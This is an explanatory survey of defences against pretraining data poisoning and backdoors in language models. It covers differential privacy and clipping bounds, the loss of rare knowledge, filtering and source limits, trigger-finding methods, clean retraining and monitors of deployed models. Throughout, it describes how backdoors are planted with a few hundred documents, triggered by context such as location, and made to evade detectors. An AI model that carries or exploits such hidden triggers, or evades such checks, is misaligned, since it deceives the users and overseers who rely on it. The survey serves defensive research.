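
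The usual way to achieve this, DP-SGD, changes each gradient step. It first clips the gradient g of every example to a maximum length C:

clipped gradient = g × min(1, C / ‖g‖)

Here ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient. The algorithm then averages the clipped gradients and adds random noise in proportion to C. Ordinary training often clips only the average gradient of the whole batch, which doesn't limit any one example's share of that average.

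Clipping gradients can weaken poisoning even without added noise. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes experiments in which poisoning made gradients larger and changed their direction. Jagielski and colleagues found that existing attacks did badly against clipping alone, but their new attack was much less sensitive to it. Clipping without noise also provides no formal guarantee.

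### Why the guarantee is empty for 250 documents

If an attacker controls k examples, the limit applies k times over:

Pr[A(D) is in O] ≤ e^(kε) × Pr[A(D′) is in O] + δ × (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a Google language model with a billion parameters, trained from the start with ε of at most 2. Suppose training on clean data would accidentally produce a certain backdoor once in a million runs. Ignoring δ, ε = 2 gives the following guarantee.

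| Poisoned examples | Factor e^(2k) | Highest chance of a backdoor that the guarantee allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 0.0007% |
| 3 | 403 | 0.04% |
| 5 | 22,000 | 2.2% |
| 7 | 1.2 million | 100% |
| 250 | e^500, about 10^217 | 100% |

Even a much smaller δ doesn't extend the guarantee to many examples. With VaultGemma's δ of 1.1 × 10^−10, the second term of the formula exceeds 1 at 13 examples, so the bound no longer limits anything. The guarantee also applies to sequences of 1,024 tokens rather than documents, and the 250 documents in the main pretraining experiment would fill about 410 sequences. A developer would need an ε of 0.008 to get the same protection against 250 examples that ε = 2 gives against one.

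An attack can fail even when the privacy guarantee is too weak to be useful. When Ma and colleagues attacked differentially private regression models, the defence held up better than the theory predicts. But the theory can overstate the risk only so far. On small image and tabular tasks, Jagielski and colleagues showed that the true ε was within roughly a factor of ten of the calculated one. Even an ε of 0.2 would give a factor of e^50 for 250 examples.

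The noise also protects less well against a group of poisoned sequences than against a single one. In each step of VaultGemma's training, the noise along any one direction was typically about 0.61C, while a single sequence could contribute at most C. If many poisoned sequences push the weights the same way, their effects add up over training, while independent noise partly cancels out. The VaultGemma team tested for memorisation and found none, but did not test for backdoors.

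### The cost in rare knowledge

Models also learn rare facts from only a few examples, so a method that limits the influence of those examples should make the facts harder to learn. Feldman's theorem about singletons implies such a loss, and VaultGemma shows it in a language model. The table compares VaultGemma, which was trained with differential privacy, with Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size trained without it. The last column subtracts the score expected from guessing on the multiple-choice tests.

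| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | Share of Gemma's score above guessing that VaultGemma kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social situations (SIQA) | 46.2% | 49.3% | 80% |
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 58% |
| Continuing an everyday scene (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 39% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 28% |

The differentially private model fell furthest behind on trivia. The two models also differ in their data and training recipe, so differential privacy may not account for the whole gap. The VaultGemma paper compares its model's overall ability to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

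In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had models write encyclopaedia articles and checked the claims in them. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.3% for Gemma 2 2B, which has twice as many parameters but was trained on the same mixture of data. GPT-2 XL scored 39.1%, even though it was released before the articles used for checking were written. VaultGemma made false statements about what it had failed to learn instead of leaving it out.

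They also trained GPT-2 on invented facts for 15 passes. With clipping but no noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass, or 15 times in total. With enough noise for an ε of 30, it needed 60 appearances per pass, or 900 in total. At an ε of 13 or below, it learned none of the facts even at 900. This suggests that noise causes most of the loss of rare knowledge. Clipping alone might therefore preserve much more of it, but the model might also learn more from poisoned documents. The exact numbers don't apply to large models. VaultGemma learned some facts at an ε of 2, probably because its training averaged the noise over batches of about 518,000 sequences.

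Differential privacy also reduces accuracy most for underrepresented groups, according to a 2019 paper by Eugene Bagdasaryan and others that Ramesh and colleagues cite. Li and colleagues argue that privacy methods meant to stop a model from memorising noise also discard unusual but valid examples, which matter for fairness.

A developer could make up for some of the lost knowledge by having the model look up rare facts when a user asks about them. Kandpal and colleagues found that a relevant paragraph in the prompt helps most with rare facts. But an attacker may be able to poison the documents the model looks up.

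### Choosing a cut-off

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, analyse the same trade-off mathematically. They began by training models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data containing different shares of poison, either gibberish or text that switches language. They then measured perplexity on clean text and found that it roughly followed a power law:

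(perplexity with poison / perplexity without poison) − 1 ≈ K × r^a

Here r is the poison rate, and K and a are fitted numbers that changed with model size and during training. Halving the poison rate halves the damage if a is 1 and cuts it to a quarter if a is 2.

This law describes general damage, not backdoors. Halder and colleagues didn't measure whether the planted triggers worked, and they used higher poison rates than most backdoor studies.

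They prove that under standard smoothness conditions a should generally be 2, yet the measured values weren't whole numbers. Their explanation is that much of the useful signal comes from rare, extreme examples, and that something in training limits how much such examples contribute. In their simplified model, a cut-off τ plays this role, much as C does in clipping. When data is plentiful, the damage is proportional to

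(A / τ^(q−1) + B × r × τ)²

A and B are constants, and a smaller q means that extreme examples carry more of the signal. The first term is the rare signal the cut-off discards, and the second is the poison it lets through. The table uses q = 2, A = B = 1 and a poison rate of 0.01%.

| Cut-off τ | Rare signal lost | Poison admitted | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.0102 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0004 |
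| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.0102 |

The best cut-off here is 100, but it depends on the poison rate, which a developer doesn't know. The cut-off also does some harm when there is no poison, because the first term remains.

The outcome is worse when the number of features grows in proportion to the number of examples, so that each feature has only a few clean examples. A single poisoned example can dominate a feature that has only one or two clean ones. Leaving out constants again, the damage in this case is 1/τ^q + r × τ². With the same numbers, the best cut-off is 10 and the damage is 0.02, 50 times higher than before. Rare facts in language are probably closer to this case, though Halder and colleagues present the link between their model and real language models as a hypothesis.

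### Filtering and deduplication

Filtering out poisoned documents before training doesn't change the learning method. The filter doesn't have to catch every one, because 100 poisoned documents failed to implant the gibberish backdoor in the main pretraining experiments. If an attacker plants 500, the filter has to remove at least 401 to leave fewer than 100, a recall of just over 80%. The required recall rises quickly if the attacker can plant more.

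| Planted documents | Recall needed to leave fewer than 100 |
|---|---|
| 250 | 60.4% |
| 500 | 80.2% |
| 5,000 | 98.0% |
| 50,000 | 99.8% |

The threshold of 100 applies to one simple backdoor and one training recipe.

*TraceGuard* (2026) reports some of the best recent results for data sets that combine text with other media. Across 19 poisoned data sets, its filter removed an average of 98.4% of the poison, and never less than 90%. It also removed 5.4% of the clean examples. The next best filter in the comparison removed 46.9% of the poison and 23% of the clean data. At these rates, 8 of 500 planted documents would get past TraceGuard and about 266 would get past the other filter.

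Discarding 5.4% of a billion documents removes 54 million. If the losses were random, a fact stated on one page would have a 5.4% chance of disappearing from the data, compared with 0.016% for a fact stated on three pages. Real losses are unlikely to be random, because many filters are designed to flag unusual text.

Such filters can also miss the poison. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), researchers poisoned fine-tuning data for three tasks, then tried to find the poison by its high perplexity. With a false-positive rate of at most 5%, the filter caught 2.8% of the poison for one task and none for the other two. The poisoned text had lower perplexity than the clean text, so a developer who discarded the highest-perplexity examples would have lost rare material and kept nearly all the poison. Filtering out unusually predictable text would have worked better on this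 data, but a developer wouldn't know beforehand whether the poison had high or low perplexity.

Training a test model on only the suspicious data set can miss a backdoor, since some backdoors form only when the model also trains on clean data.

Deduplication removes repeated copies of a text, so the model trains on it fewer times. This would work against an attacker who posts the same page many times, but it would do little against the 250 documents in the main experiment, because their text differed. Deduplication also removes repetition that helps a model learn rare facts, although exact copies probably help less than varied statements of the same fact.

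### Keeping records of sources

If developers record where each document came from, they can remove everything from a source that turns out to be malicious. They can also limit how much any one source contributes. With a limit of 10 documents per website, for example, an attacker would need 50 websites to place 500 documents.

A strict limit on how much text each source can contribute would exclude rare knowledge, because a single website may hold most of what is online about a village or a minority language. Records of where text came from are less useful if the attacker adds text to many reputable sites. No published test appears to measure how well source limits prevent backdoors in pretraining.

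### Finding a trigger in a trained model

A model that has memorised poisoned examples may reproduce them, which gives developers a way to look for the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a Microsoft scanner that tries to extract such examples from a model, searches them for recurring strings, and ranks those strings by their effect on the model's output and attention. Developers don't need to know the trigger or the planted behaviour in advance. In tests on backdoors with a fixed output, the scanner flagged 36 of 41 poisoned models and none of 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%.

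The scanner focuses on fixed triggers and may miss those that depend on context. This matters in practice because a backdoor can respond to ordinary circumstances. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) built agents whose triggers included the user's location and language.

Another method, from *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), looks for the general kind of prompt that activates a backdoor. In a 7-billion-parameter model, it ranked phrases related to the real trigger first, but none of them activated the backdoor. The ranking would narrow a developer's search, but the developer would still have to find the trigger.

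*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to search for triggers without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. This measure is nearly useless by itself because unrelated clean fine-tunes give similar rankings (correlation 0.78), so Khilar compared each token's score with its scores in a few clean fine-tunes. The top-ranked token was then part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models.

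Attackers who adapted to Khilar's method reduced its success to zero, in one case without weakening the backdoor at all. The method also needs a trusted original model, so it can't find a backdoor planted during pretraining. Finding a trigger doesn't remove the backdoor, which still worked 97% of the time after Khilar restored all the weights that the method had examined.

Results on harder tests have been poor. Khilar cites the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition in which gradient-based searches recovered about 16% of the triggers, roughly as many as a baseline that sampled random sentences.

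Researchers have had more success at recognising a trigger while the model is processing it. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites simple classifiers that used a model's activations to detect when it was about to misbehave. They scored above 99%, where guessing would score 50%. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports separating triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. But the researchers in that study already knew the trigger, and some of the internal features that detected it did not control the planted behaviour.

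### Can an attacker make a trigger impossible to work out?

A backdoor can respond to a general rule instead of one phrase, so blocking individual triggers may not be enough. An attacker would have a lasting advantage if nobody else could work out the rule, much as only the holder of a secret key can sign a message. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker can't gain this advantage when the rule reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples.

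To acquire the backdoor, a model has to learn the rule from labelled examples during training. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could repeat the training and get a model that follows the rule equally well. If the rule is too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn, training can't implant it.

Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The triggers were lists of 16 numbers that satisfied a secret rule, and the attacker and defender had equal amounts of data, including 10,000 triggers. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

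| Secret rule | Attacker's accuracy on new lists | Defender's accuracy on new lists |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on one position in the list | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Depends on a weighted sum of all 16 | 50–51% | 48–51% |

With the harder rule, the models still classified 82–87% of their training examples correctly. They had memorised many of the examples without learning the rule.

The paper shows only that once developers have enough representative examples of a backdoor's triggers, working out the rule behind them is no harder than implanting it was. It doesn't show that developers can detect a backdoor, find a first example of its trigger or remove it. Getting enough examples remains the main obstacle. In a further experiment, the defender looked for them with an existing search method. This worked as well as having the true labels when the trigger consisted of one or two strings, but usually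 failed when it required ten. The search also relied on knowing the response the attacker had planted.

The proof doesn't cover attackers who can edit a model's weights directly, which someone who can only plant documents on the web can't do. Khilar summarises work showing that some backdoors inserted by editing weights are provably undetectable, even to someone with full access to the weights.

### Further training on clean data

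Clean training can weaken a backdoor, but Hu and colleagues found that one could survive full post-training. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that targeted latent adversarial training improved backdoor removal in the models tested, even when the trigger was unknown. This method disturbs the model's internal activations to provoke bad behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite the disturbance.

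Clean training that lasts long enough to make a model forget what it learned from a few hundred poisoned documents may also make it forget facts it learned from a few hundred ordinary ones, because forgetting isn't selective.

### Checks on a deployed model

A developer can also monitor a deployed model, which leaves its knowledge intact. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) describes a monitor that compares a model's answers with a safe baseline and also tests it on questions with known answers. In a test on only one backdoored model, the monitor classified 92.5% of cases correctly, with no false alarms. If half of the cases contained the trigger, that means it caught 85% of those.

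False alarms can be a serious problem in ordinary use. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) examined a detector for a related attack, which poisons an agent's stored memory rather than its training data. The detector flagged 24.7% of harmless sessions when the agent could choose whether to consult its memory, and 57.6% when it had to. It raised an alarm whenever an agent consulted its memory before sending something, which agents often have good reason to do.

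Restricting what an agent may do is simpler. If a person has to approve each command, they could stop a harmful one, such as the command in Hu and colleagues' experiments, as long as they recognised the harm. This would work whatever the trigger was, but it wouldn't help against a backdoor that only changes what the model writes.
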